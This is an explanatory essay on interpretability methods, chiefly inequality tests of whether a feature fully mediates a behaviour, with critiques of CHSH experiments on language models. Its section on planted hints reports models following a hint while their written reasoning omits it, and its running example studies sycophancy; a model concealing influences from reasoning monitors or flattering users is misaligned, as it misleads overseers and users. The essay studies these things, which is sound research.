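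The guarantee applies only to the interventions the researcher chose. In another experiment, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method makes the estimate of a score reliable but can't show that the score captures the causal structure of interest.

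### Scores tested on planted failures

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty scores on simulated systems whose correct explanations they knew. They also ran six experiments with subtly wrong explanations.

One experiment included a hidden variable, which the researchers call a confounder. The explanation was that the starting numbers of predators and prey determine the final numbers, but the simulation also multiplied the final number of prey by a factor that depended on an extra resource. Another experiment included a backup path. The explanation was that X affects M and M affects Y, but Y also came on whenever two omitted variables, a and b, differed, which happened only if someone disturbed them.

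Interchange intervention accuracy missed both problems, as did the general scores that compare only outputs or internal representations. The researchers' own score, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected both, along with the other four errors. It compares the system with the explanation after interventions on several variables at once, including variables the explanation omits. When the researchers stopped intervening on the omitted variables, the score missed both the resource and the backup path.

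The resource isn't a confounder in the usual sense, because it affects only the outcome and not the proposed cause. The test also found it by changing it directly. Researchers can change any activation outside a proposed circuit in an open network, but they can't change a variable they have no access to, such as whatever made one user state an opinion and another not. The study therefore supports changing the parts of a network that an explanation ignores, but it doesn't show that the score is reliable when there are unmeasured common causes.

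About 30 interventions were usually enough to catch most of the wrong explanations. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network. If an explanation fails on one input in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

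They also tried two algorithms that check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The algorithms have different intermediate variables, but both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 perfect ways in total to match the two algorithms to parts of the network.

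A network this small has few inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. In a larger model, more varied inputs might eliminate some candidates, but there are also far more possible circuits.

Some of this overlap is harmless. If the opinion affects feature A, which affects feature B, which determines the answer, then A and B can both be full mediators. But suppose the opinion affects the answer only through A and B, and neither feature affects the other. A researcher can then set A to its state without the opinion and B to its state with the opinion. If A is a full mediator, the model must answer as it does without the opinion, and if B is, it must answer as it does with the opinion. When those answers differ, the two claims can't both be true, and a single run will refute at least one of them. By contrast, two circuits can each be able to produce a behaviour on their own, so showing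 that one can do so doesn't rule out the other.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Researchers often don't say which of these claims they are making. Lin and Liu reviewed ten papers, and none had a section setting out the assumptions its causal claims needed. Six discussed some of the assumptions, and four stated none. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant, and that the chosen output measure reflects the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't test either of the first two. Five of the ten papers still used a score of this kind to support a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part.

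Lin and Liu also report that none of another 30 papers had a section on assumptions. But the two people who coded those papers saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had such a section. The full-text review of ten papers is better evidence, though it is small.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. Typically, a patching experiment shows that a component can change a behaviour, and the researchers then say they have found "the circuit" for it. But other components might produce the same change, and the behaviour might survive without this one. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions as a step towards testing whether a component is necessary as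 well as sufficient.

A language model made the initial judgements. People checked its judgements on 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. Treating phrases such as "the circuit" as mere names lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that this measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. Their scheme also counts "mediates" as a claim that patching can support. That is reasonable if "mediates" means carrying some of the effect on average, but full mediation is a claim about every prompt.

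### How an inequality differs from these tests

Full mediation means the cue affects the answer only through M, but other things may affect the answer too. Many current tests allow fewer of these other influences, so they can reject an explanation even when full mediation holds.

| Test | Prediction | Must the experimenter set activations? | Could it fail under full mediation? |
|---|---|---|---|
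| Interchange intervention | Network and algorithm give the same output after matched swaps | Yes | Yes, if the algorithm omits something else that affects the answer |
| Circuit faithfulness | The circuit alone behaves like the full model | Yes | Yes, if the circuit omits steps between M and the answer |
| Causal Abstraction Error | System and explanation still match when omitted variables change | Yes | Yes, if any omitted variable affects the answer |
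| Patching between runs of one prompt | The answer matches the run that supplied M | Yes | Only if the patch or the measurement of M is faulty |
| Four-point test, with the cue as A and M as B | The result is zero | Yes | Only if the patch or the measurement of M is faulty |
| Instrumental inequality | The sum of certain frequencies is at most 1 | No | Only through chance, a non-random cue or a faulty measurement of M |

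The 300 prompts from the first section illustrate the difference. Full mediation held, but the model never agreed on a third of them. Suppose a researcher proposes the algorithm "agree if the feature is on" and swaps in an "on" state. The algorithm is wrong for that third of prompts. The low score is evidence against the algorithm, but not evidence that the opinion affects the answer by another route. The extra resource in the predator-prey simulation is a similar case, because the causal graph behind Pearl's inequality allows any number of hidden influences on the outcome.

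Hidden common causes are less of a problem for patching than for ordinary observation because, as with paired runs, the rest of the prompt stays the same. This holds only if the patch changes nothing but M. A head's output from a chemistry question may encode the topic as well as the user's view, and if the topic also affects the answer, the patch introduces a common cause. Taking the activation from the same prompt without the opinion avoids this, a precaution that the instrumental inequality doesn't require.

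The tests also differ in what a failure means. An average recovery of 90% might mean recovering 90% of the effect on every prompt, or all of it on nine prompts in ten and none on the tenth. A violation of the instrumental inequality is easier to interpret, because the excess over the limit of 1 is a minimum share of prompts with a direct effect, as in table A. That limit also follows from the hypothesis, so researchers don't have to choose a cutoff for refutation, as they do with a recovery score.

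Some wrong explanations, though, can be refuted only by an intervention. In another of the planted failures, an input x determined both m and y, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, but the wrong explanation was that x affects y through m. Because y always equals 1.5m + 0.5, every recorded case fits that explanation, and no inequality on the recorded data could refute it. But when the researchers changed m directly, y stayed the same.

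## Have inequality tests been run on language models, and what did they rule out?

Apparently nobody has yet used an inequality of this kind to test a claim about a network's internal mechanism. A search in early December 2026 found no study that derived an inequality from a hypothesised feature or circuit and checked it against a network's data. The search was for work that combined language models or interpretability with instrumental inequalities, partial identification (reporting the range of answers that the data allow) or bounds on direct effects. It was narrow, so it could have missed such a study.

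The nearest match, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026), uses language models as measuring instruments. It examines what can be learned about how common something is when the only evidence is yes/no reports from models that may all make the same mistakes. Suppose the models say yes for 70% of documents. Without any information about their errors, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and adding models or prompts wouldn't narrow that range. Outside information about the errors would narrow it. For example, if the models say yes for at most 20% of the documents where the right answer is no, the true share must be at least 62.5%. These limits apply to the documents and don't test any claim about how the models work.

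Other researchers have tested language models against a famous inequality from physics, and they report violations.

### The CHSH limit

John Bell derived the first inequality of this type in 1964. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a more practical version, known as CHSH after their initials.

Imagine two people in separate rooms. The first gets one of two questions, A or A′, and the second gets B or B′. Each answers +1 or −1. They may have agreed on a strategy beforehand, but neither knows which question the other got. Let E(A, B) be the average product of their answers when the questions are A and B. It is 1 if the answers always match and −1 if they never do. The CHSH quantity is

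S = E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′) − E(A, B),

and it has to be between −2 and 2. (Papers differ on which term gets the minus sign, but the limit is the same.)

For a fixed strategy, let a, a′, b and b′ be the answers it gives to the four questions. Then S equals a(b′ − b) + a′(b′ + b). If b and b′ are the same, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. So S is 2 or −2 for every strategy, and an average over strategies must lie between −2 and 2.

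The proof assumes that each answer depends only on its own question and the shared strategy, and that the strategy doesn't depend on which questions come up. The first assumption rules out certain arrows in the causal graph, as full mediation does, and the second serves the same purpose as the coin flip. Measurements on entangled particles can reach 2√2, about 2.83, and the arithmetic maximum is 4.

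### Horses, tigers and a prompt that lists every test

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini four tests that they had earlier given to people. Each test asks for a good example of "The Animal Acts" from four options, which combine two animals with two sounds. Horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1, and bear, cat, whinnies and meows count as −1. The last two columns show what ChatGPT chose when the researchers guided it through the tests in a conversation.

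| Test | Animals | Sounds | ChatGPT's choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Horse or bear | Growls or whinnies | The horse whinnies | −1 |
| A, B′ | Horse or bear | Snorts or meows | The horse snorts | +1 |
| A′, B | Tiger or cat | Growls or whinnies | The tiger growls | +1 |
| A′, B′ | Tiger or cat | Snorts or meows | The cat meows | +1 |

These choices give S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and Gemini's conversation also gave 4. The researchers then asked each model for 81 rounds of the four tests, to match an earlier experiment in which 81 people had scored 2.42. With a prompt that encouraged imagination, ChatGPT scored 2.25 and Gemini 2.12. With a neutral prompt, ChatGPT scored 3.09 and Gemini 4. (The published frequencies for ChatGPT, which list "The Cat Whinnies" at 22%, would give 3.53 instead of 3.09. They give 3.09 if that 22% belongs to "The Cat Growls", which seems more likely.)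 The version that Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues published in June 2026 identifies the models as GPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Aerts and colleagues conclude that the models' answers don't follow classical probability, and that the "code" the models acquire in training is structurally quantum.

A much simpler explanation is that the model had access to all the options, since each prompt listed all four tests and asked for ten rounds of them, or eleven in the last prompt. The process that chose the animal also had access to the sounds, so the experiment's design already violated the first assumption behind the limit.

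If the choice of animal depended only on which animals were on offer, ChatGPT would have picked the tiger equally often with either pair of sounds. In the published results for the neutral prompt, it picked the tiger 78% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, and 4% when they were snorts and meows. People showed a similar pattern, at 86% and 23%. This failed equality refutes the claim that the sounds don't affect the choice of animal, without any need for S. Because tigers don't meow, that claim was already implausible.

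A program that reads both questions can reach 4 in two lines. Let x be the first question and y the second:

```
first = 1
second = -1 if (x == "A" and y == "B") else 1
```

The product is −1 for A and B and +1 for the other three pairs, so S = 4. The program involves nothing quantum and uses no random numbers.

This program would fail the same check that the tiger failed, because its second answer depends on the first question. It would pass if it flipped a coin each time and, on tails, reversed the signs of both answers. Each answer would then be +1 half the time, whatever the questions were, but the products wouldn't change, so S would still be 4. A responder that sees both questions can therefore exceed the limit by ordinary computation, even if its separate answers pass the check.

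### The dispute over what the values mean

Sienicki (2026) raised a related objection in a comment on an earlier version of the paper. Besides calculating S under four conditions, a Bell test needs each answer to depend only on its own setting, and the hidden variables to be independent of the settings. In the language model experiment, the settings are part of the prompt, which affects the model's internal state. Sienicki therefore sees the values of S as evidence that the answers depend strongly on context, not that they are entangled.

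Sienicki also points out that 4 is too high for the earlier version's interpretation, "much stronger entanglement", because entangled particles cannot exceed 2.83. A third complaint is that the earlier experiment on people used a t-test to show that 2.42 was significantly above 2, but it isn't clear what the test counted as one observation. The 81 rounds from each language model have a similar problem, because they came from only eight replies. The prompt told the model to disregard its previous answers, but those answers were still in the text it was continuing.

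Sienicki suggests running something closer to a Bell test by using an isolated instance of the model for each party, assigning the settings at random, controlling the sampling conditions, and reporting the uncertainty in the results.

The revised paper doesn't list Sienicki's comment in its references, and its prompts still present all four tests together, but it partly answers the comment. Aerts and colleagues say that the separation between measurement sites matters in physics, where the surprise is that distant particles are correlated. In language, they are interested in how words behave differently in combination than alone, which they call "entanglement". They also cite the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky to argue that a violation proves no classical probability model fits.

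The first part of this answer is a choice of terminology and implies nothing about the model's mechanism. The second part is wrong if it means that ordinary probability can't describe the answers. A violation rules out any single joint distribution over the answers to A, A′, B and B′ that stays the same across the four tests. The two-line program has no such distribution either, though it is an ordinary program. *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability* (2026) makes the same point about physics experiments. It studies models in which the detectors behave randomly, in a way that depends on their settings. A broad class of these models satisfies the CHSH limit, but the paper also constructs one, entirely within standard probability theory, that reaches the maximum violation.

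### Four instances that can't see each other

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) had already used separate model instances in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*. They gave language models sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow". Each of the four settings was a short description of a persona, such as a surgeon or a bus driver. A separate agent for each setting interpreted both words, and another model call classified each interpretation as one of two meanings, scored +1 or −1. The researchers then averaged how well the interpretations matched for each pair of agents.

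They ran the experiment eight times.

| Trials in the run | S (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.33 |
| 200 | 1.83 |

Agostino and colleagues describe the higher values as significant violations, but they report no standard errors, and the largest run gave a value below 2. They do warn that a value above 2 could arise because one party's answers depend on the other's setting.

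That shouldn't happen here, because each agent saw only its own persona. The values above 2 are also puzzling because every trial produced an answer for all four settings, unlike in a physics experiment, where each particle undergoes only one of its two possible measurements. The proof of the limit therefore applies to the recorded numbers themselves, with no assumptions about where they came from. For each word, the four scores in a trial must give 2 or −2, so no average over words and trials can exceed 2.

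The procedure as described therefore can't produce 2.8 or 2.44. Perhaps the calculation used different answers for different pairs of agents, so S could exceed 2 by chance. With 5 trials per pair and averages of about 0.5, the standard error of S would be roughly 0.77. Even with 50 trials, it would be about 0.24, and 2.33 would be less than 1.5 standard errors above the limit of 2.

### A calculation that ignores disagreement

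Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in the follow-up, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*. They collected about 26,000 trials from 24 models, 16 of which gave enough usable answers. They used five pairs of ambiguous words and varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word. S was above 2 in 509 (36%) of 1,420 combinations of model, words and settings. It ranged from about 0.3 to 4.0 and clustered around 2 for every model.

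Four separate instances again answered in each trial, with no shared state, but the researchers used a different formula for S, borrowed from quantum mechanics. Four numbers measured how well each pair of instances matched in a trial, and the researchers scaled them so that their squares added up to 1. They then defined E for each pair as four times the average of its squared number across trials.

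Squaring removes the minus signs, so two instances that always disagree get the same E as two that always agree, although CHSH is supposed to distinguish them. The four values of E always add up to 4, so S is 4 minus twice the value for the pair with the minus sign. S exceeds 2 whenever that pair's value is below 1, the average of the four.

Suppose the sentence contains "bank" and "bat". Three of the instances interpret "bank" as a financial institution and "bat" as a baseball bat. The fourth, which has setting B′, interprets "bank" the same way but "bat" as an animal. In the table, as in the paper, the pair A, B′ has the minus sign.

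| Pair | Ordinary average match | Value under the 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 2 |
| A, B′ (subtracted) | 0 | 0 |
| A′, B | 1 | 2 |
| A′, B′ | 0 | 0 |
| S | 2 | 4 |

One unusual reading of "bat" is enough to produce the maximum. An average of products of +1 and −1 cannot be 2, so the values in the last column aren't the quantities that the limit of 2 applies to. If every pair either matches on both words or differs on both, the formula gives exactly 2, which probably explains why the results cluster at 2.

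The researchers' software, Agostino's *Quantum Semantic Toolkit (QSTK)*, can average the products directly or apply the quantum formula. Its example script makes one call per setting, keeps only the trials with all four answers, and then applies the quantum formula. Averaging the products directly over those trials could never give more than 2.

Agostino and colleagues argue that if interpretation is contextual in the sense that Bell's test measures, researchers should study models through their behaviour instead of trying to isolate mechanisms such as features and circuits, because the mechanism can't be separated into parts. Their data don't support this conclusion. Four calls with no shared state satisfy the assumptions behind the limit of 2 by design, so a value clearly above it would suggest a mistake in the experiment or the calculation.

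The CHSH limit could be informative if nobody knew in advance whether one answer depended on the other's setting. For example, a prompt might contain two unrelated questions, each with or without a user's opinion, and a researcher might claim that each opinion affects only the answer to its own question. A value of S above 2 would refute that claim. The researcher should first check the simpler prediction that adding an opinion on one question doesn't change how often the model gives each answer to the other. S adds information when those rates stay the same but the two opinions together affect how often the answers match, as in the program with the coin.

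### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Another kind of experiment comes closer to testing a mediator. The experimenter plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a note that claims to reveal the answer, and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. People who monitor models by reading their reasoning want any effect of the hint on the answer to be disclosed in that reasoning.

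This is a full-mediation claim. The cue Z is the hint, the mediator M is whether the reasoning mentions it, and the behaviour Y is whether the model gives the hinted answer. The frequencies below are invented.

| Table D | No mention, other answer | No mention, hinted answer | Mention, other answer | Mention, hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| With the hint | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

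Under the monotone inequality, the combination of no mention and the hinted answer can't become more common when the experimenter adds the hint. In table D, its frequency rises from 0.10 to 0.38. So on at least 28% of questions, the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it. That is about a third of the 85% of questions where the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

Monotonicity was a debatable assumption for the "user's view" feature, but it holds here. Reasoning can't mention a hint that isn't there, so adding the hint can never turn a mention into a non-mention. Pearl's original inequality gives the same result without assuming monotonicity, since 0.90 + 0.38 = 1.28, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.28.

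The hint raises the share of hinted answers from 10% to 50%. To satisfy the inequality, a model would have to mention the hint in at least 40 of every 50 hinted answers, or 80%, compared with 24% in table D.

A study may report less than table D does. Suppose it reports only that, out of 1,000 questions, 400 answers changed to the hinted one and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 100 of these. Model output is usually random, so some of the other 300 answers might have changed even without the hint. If the output weren't random, each of the 300 would be a counterexample. The inequality can account for the randomness if the study also reports how often the model gives the hinted answer without the hint. If that rate is 10%, the hint must have had an unmentioned effect on at least 30% − 10% = 20% of questions. The test can't be run on a study that reports only the mention rate among changed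 answers, which is 25% here.

The person or program that decides what counts as a mention can make mistakes. Such mistakes would explain the whole violation in table D only if the grader missed 70% of the real mentions among the hinted answers, finding them in 24% of those answers when 80% contained one. Occasional oversights wouldn't cause an error that large, but a very narrow definition of "mention" might.

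The violation refutes the claim that the hint works only when the reasoning acknowledges it. It doesn't refute mediation by the reasoning as a whole. The hint might lead the model to write a persuasive argument for the hinted answer without saying where the idea came from, and that argument could then determine the answer. Recording only whether the reasoning mentions the hint groups such arguments with reasoning that the hint never influenced. The violation also doesn't count against mediation by an internal feature. A single feature that represents the hinted answer could carry the entire effect in every run, whether or not the model writes anything about it.

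A model could also pass this test without being any more honest. If it mentioned the hint whenever there was one, the inequality would hold whatever the model answered, as it does for any mediator that the cue always changes. The model might write that the hint is irrelevant and then follow it anyway. To find out whether the mention affects the answer, an experimenter would have to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

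## What would a sound inequality test of a feature or circuit look like?

Testing an internal feature takes more planning than checking whether a model mentions a hint, which requires only the model's written reasoning. Nobody appears to have run an inequality test on an internal feature, so the plan below is a proposal. It uses the sycophancy example, and all its data are invented.

### A plan for the sycophancy example

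1. Write 4,000 separate questions, not many versions of a few templates. For each one, choose the wrong answer that the user would favour, then flip a coin to decide whether to include the user's opinion.
2. Decide what counts as "on" and "off" before looking at these data. If the feature is often exactly zero, "off" can mean zero. Otherwise, choose a threshold on a separate sample, and measure how often the answer changes when the feature's strength varies within "off" or within "on".
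3. Run each prompt once, and record the feature's state and the model's answer.
4. Test Pearl's instrumental inequality, then the stricter monotone inequalities.
5. On more prompts from the same pool, switch the feature on or off, with and without the opinion, by copying in states from ordinary prompts. Compare the agreement rates with the limits that Kang and Tian derive in *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, and with each other.
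6. Report the smallest share of prompts with a direct effect that fits the data, and its margin of error.

The experimenter should also write down decisions in advance, such as how large a direct effect would matter, whether the opinion could turn the feature off for some prompts, and which inequality is the main one. The obvious choice is the inequality that limits "off, agrees", because a bypass would probably make the model agree more often while the feature is off. Fixed criteria can eliminate many hypotheses. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, set thresholds before generating the test data and rejected 13 of 15 candidates. Kadu and colleagues recommend recording when the researcher made each decision and whether they had already seen any data.

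Suppose the untouched runs produce table B again.

| Table B | Off, disagrees | Off, agrees | On, disagrees | On, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the opinion | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With the opinion | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The instrumental inequality holds, but the share of prompts in "off, agrees" rises by 8 percentage points, which violates a monotone inequality. With 2,000 prompts in each group, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the true rise is at least 6.2 points. So if the opinion never turns the feature off, it directly changes the answer on at least 6.2% of prompts. Kwon and Roth provide a free R package, TestMechs, for this kind of calculation.

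Now suppose that with the feature switched off, the model agrees on 20% of prompts without the opinion and 36% with it. Both rates are within the limits of 18% and 50%, but full mediation requires them to be equal. If the intervention is sound, the opinion has a direct effect on at least about 16% of prompts when the feature is off. A defender of full mediation would have to explain both this result, which doesn't depend on monotonicity, and the result from the untouched runs, which doesn't depend on the intervention.

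### How to interpret the results

In the table below, the intervention check tests whether setting the feature to the state it already had leaves the answers unchanged. The last test compares agreement rates with and without the opinion while the experimenter holds the feature fixed.

| Instrumental inequality | Monotone inequalities | Intervention check | Equal rates with feature fixed | Most likely meaning |
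|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Hold | Passes | Yes | No evidence against full mediation, though a bypass could still exist |
| Holds | Fail | Passes | No | The opinion has a direct effect |
| Holds | Fail | Passes | Yes | The opinion turns the feature off for some prompts, or direct effects cancel out when the feature is fixed |
| Holds | Hold | Passes | No | There is a bypass that the untouched runs don't reveal, or the intervention started one |
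| Fails | Fail | Passes | No | The opinion has a direct effect, even without assuming monotonicity |
| Either | Either | Fails | Either | The intervention is faulty, so only the untouched runs count |

These interpretations assume a random cue, sound bins and enough data to rule out chance. Any data that violate the instrumental inequality also violate a monotone inequality. If the instrumental inequality fails and the intervention check passes, the rates with the feature fixed should also differ for at least one feature state. If they don't, the experimenter should look for a mistake, such as using a different mix of prompts in the two experiments.

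In the third row, paired runs can show which explanation is right. The fourth row is harder to interpret, and self-repair is one possible cause.

### Trying the test on a planted bypass

Researchers should first try the test on networks whose mechanisms they know. For their benchmark *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. During training, they swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised the network if its output changed. When they omitted this penalty, some components outside the circuit still had large effects on the output. A weaker penalty might therefore leave a larger bypass around the circuit, but researchers would have to measure its size after training.

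Adding a bypass by hand gives more control. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and turned on only when an intervention pushed the model's activations further in some direction than any of those prompts had. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see exactly which answers depended on them.

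For the sycophancy test, an experimenter could plant a bypass that carries the opinion to the answer on 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of prompts. They should also vary the type of bypass. In the table, the second and third bypasses act only on prompts where the feature stays off in ordinary runs.

| Planted bypass | Monotone test | Feature switched off, with and without the opinion | Paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
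| None, but a strong hidden common cause | No violation | Equal agreement rates | No direct effects |
| Makes the model agree on 10% of prompts | Violation, unless other prompts hide it | Rates differ by 10 points | Direct effects on 10% |
| Causes agreement on 5% and prevents it on 5% | No violation | Equal agreement rates | Direct effects on 10% |
| Starts only when an experimenter suppresses the feature | No violation | Rates differ | No direct effects |

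Testing the network without a bypass is as important as testing the others, because a test that rejects everything would also detect every bypass. Méloux and colleagues compared explanation scores on both correct and broken explanations, and several scores wrongly gave the correct ones a high error.

The experimenter can compare the inequality test with paired runs on the same data by running every prompt both ways, then flipping a coin for each prompt to choose which run to keep for the test. Repeating the coin flips gives many datasets without running the network again, so the experimenter can measure how often the test detects a bypass of each size.

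Apart from sampling error, paired runs should find direct effects on at least as large a share of prompts as the lower bound, because they count the affected prompts directly. If the monotone bound is 8% but the paired runs find direct effects on only 3% of prompts, the opinion probably turns the feature off on some prompts, which the pairs would also show. If the pairs show no such prompts, the data or the code probably contains an error.

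The untouched runs can also be used to predict the result of a patching experiment in which the prompt includes the opinion but the feature is set to the state it had without it. In table B, 18% of prompts have the feature off and the model agreeing when the opinion is present. Under monotonicity, the feature was also off in those prompts without the opinion, so a sound patch leaves their answers unchanged. Prompts where the feature stays on and the model agrees make up between 30% and 40% of all prompts. In the 20% of prompts where the opinion turns the feature on, the patch turns it back off, and the answers could be anything. The patched agreement rate should therefore be between 48% and 78%.

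Since the model agrees on 40% of prompts without the opinion, the average natural direct effect under monotonicity is between 8 and 38 points. If patching gave an agreement rate of 41%, the effect would be only 1 point, so either monotonicity would be false or the patch would have disturbed something else. Without monotonicity, the range is −40 to 60 points. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that such a range can sometimes exclude zero when the treatment is random, even without further assumptions, but the range for table B includes zero.

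### Backups that start when a feature is removed

When an experimenter removes a component, other parts of the network often compensate, an effect called self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small and tested it on the indirect object task. The model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by another 0.57.

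The effect isn't limited to one circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and would be an obvious cause of such backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy self-repair across several models and a wide range of text. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in a vision model. It depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on how much the removal disturbed the network.

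Researchers agree less about how self-repair works. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it in the indirect object task to two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score, and do so less once the Name Movers are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true, and gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in one or two important neurons. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components they tested changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would stay flat and then rise. Most of those 68 components already opposed the important neurons before the signal was weakened.

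Gong and colleagues' results partly support this view, because their backups already contributed something before the removal and responded more as more Name Movers were removed. But some components may still be true backups, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and one position in the text, and only seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object circuit followed the straight-line rule.

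### How both tests can be right

The inequalities for untouched runs use only states that the network reaches on its own, so testing them can't trigger a backup. Suppose that without the opinion, the feature is always off and the model never agrees. The opinion turns the feature on in 60% of prompts, and the model agrees on exactly those. These data satisfy every inequality. But when an experimenter includes the opinion and suppresses the feature, a backup that reads the opinion directly makes the model agree on 45% of prompts, whereas full mediation would require 0%.

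The intervention correctly refuted full mediation, because the definition covers feature states that the experimenter imposes. The inequality test was also right not to report a violation, because in ordinary runs the answer never changes unless the feature does. Someone who monitors the model by reading the feature may care most about those runs, while a developer who wants to remove sycophancy by suppressing the feature needs the intervention result. Patching alone could have suggested that the opinion often bypasses the feature in ordinary use. Paired runs without an intervention would avoid that mistake too, so this advantage of the inequality test matters most when pairs aren't available.

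Full mediation can hold even when a later component compensates for the feature. Suppose the user's opinion reaches the answer only through the feature, which adds 4 logits to the user's answer, and a later component responds to the feature by subtracting 2. Removing the feature lowers the model's preference for that answer by only 2 logits, as if a backup had replaced half of the feature's effect. Full mediation still holds, so neither test should reject it. A backup is a bypass only if the opinion reaches it without passing through the feature.

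An intervention can also start a bypass by combining activations in an unusual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it could also activate a route that the network does not normally use.

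Liu and Chen's experiments suggest that the risk depends on the method. Liu and Chen searched automatically for edits that would change a pronoun. In models with planted pathways that produced visibly unusual activity in single neurons, 81–100% of the successful edits relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods depended on unusual single-neuron activity. But the check for this activity caught at most 2.6% of the cases where planted pathways kept every neuron within its usual range, so it could have missed similar pathways in the unmodified models.

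### Is full mediation too strong a claim?

Blackwell and colleagues object that one mediator rarely explains a whole effect, and this applies to large models too. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in the one or two most important neurons, the model lost only 53–57% of its preference for the right verdict, so rejecting full mediation by those neurons would be unsurprising.

The lower bound on direct effects can also test weaker claims, such as that the opinion bypasses the feature on at most 5% of prompts. With 2,000 prompts per group, table B would refute this claim under monotonicity, because the 95% lower limit is 6.2%. With 500 per group, the limit would be 4.4%, which is too low to refute it.

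The bound counts changed answers but doesn't measure how much of the effect a feature carries. A bypass might supply 40% of the shift in logits without changing any answer by itself. The test would miss this bypass, and a developer who suppressed the feature might still see some sycophancy on questions where the model was nearly undecided. Researchers still need patching to measure the feature's share of the logit shift.

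### Is the test too easy to pass?

The opposite objection is that the inequalities allow too much, which is true of the instrumental inequality in table B's setting. The feature is off in 60% of prompts without the opinion and 40% of prompts with it. These shares add up to only 100%, as do the shares with the feature on, so the opinion could directly change every answer without violating the inequality.

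The monotone inequalities do better, but they can still miss a bypass because the opinion turns the feature on in 20% of prompts. If the model already agreed on all of those prompts without the opinion, adding the opinion would move them all out of the "off, agrees" group. A bypass could then make the model agree on another 20% of prompts, half of those where the feature stays off, without being detected, because these prompts would replace the ones that left the group.

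The test could also miss a bypass of the same size where the feature stays on, if the model disagreed on all the prompts where the opinion turned the feature on. In the worst case, then, it could miss a bypass that causes agreement on 40% of all prompts. This would require the feature to prevent agreement wherever the opinion turns it on, which is unlikely for a feature that supposedly causes sycophancy. If the model instead agreed with one in six of those prompts without the opinion, as is typical when the feature is off, the test could miss a bypass on only about 3% of prompts where the feature stays off. Any number of direct effects in opposite directions could still cancel out.

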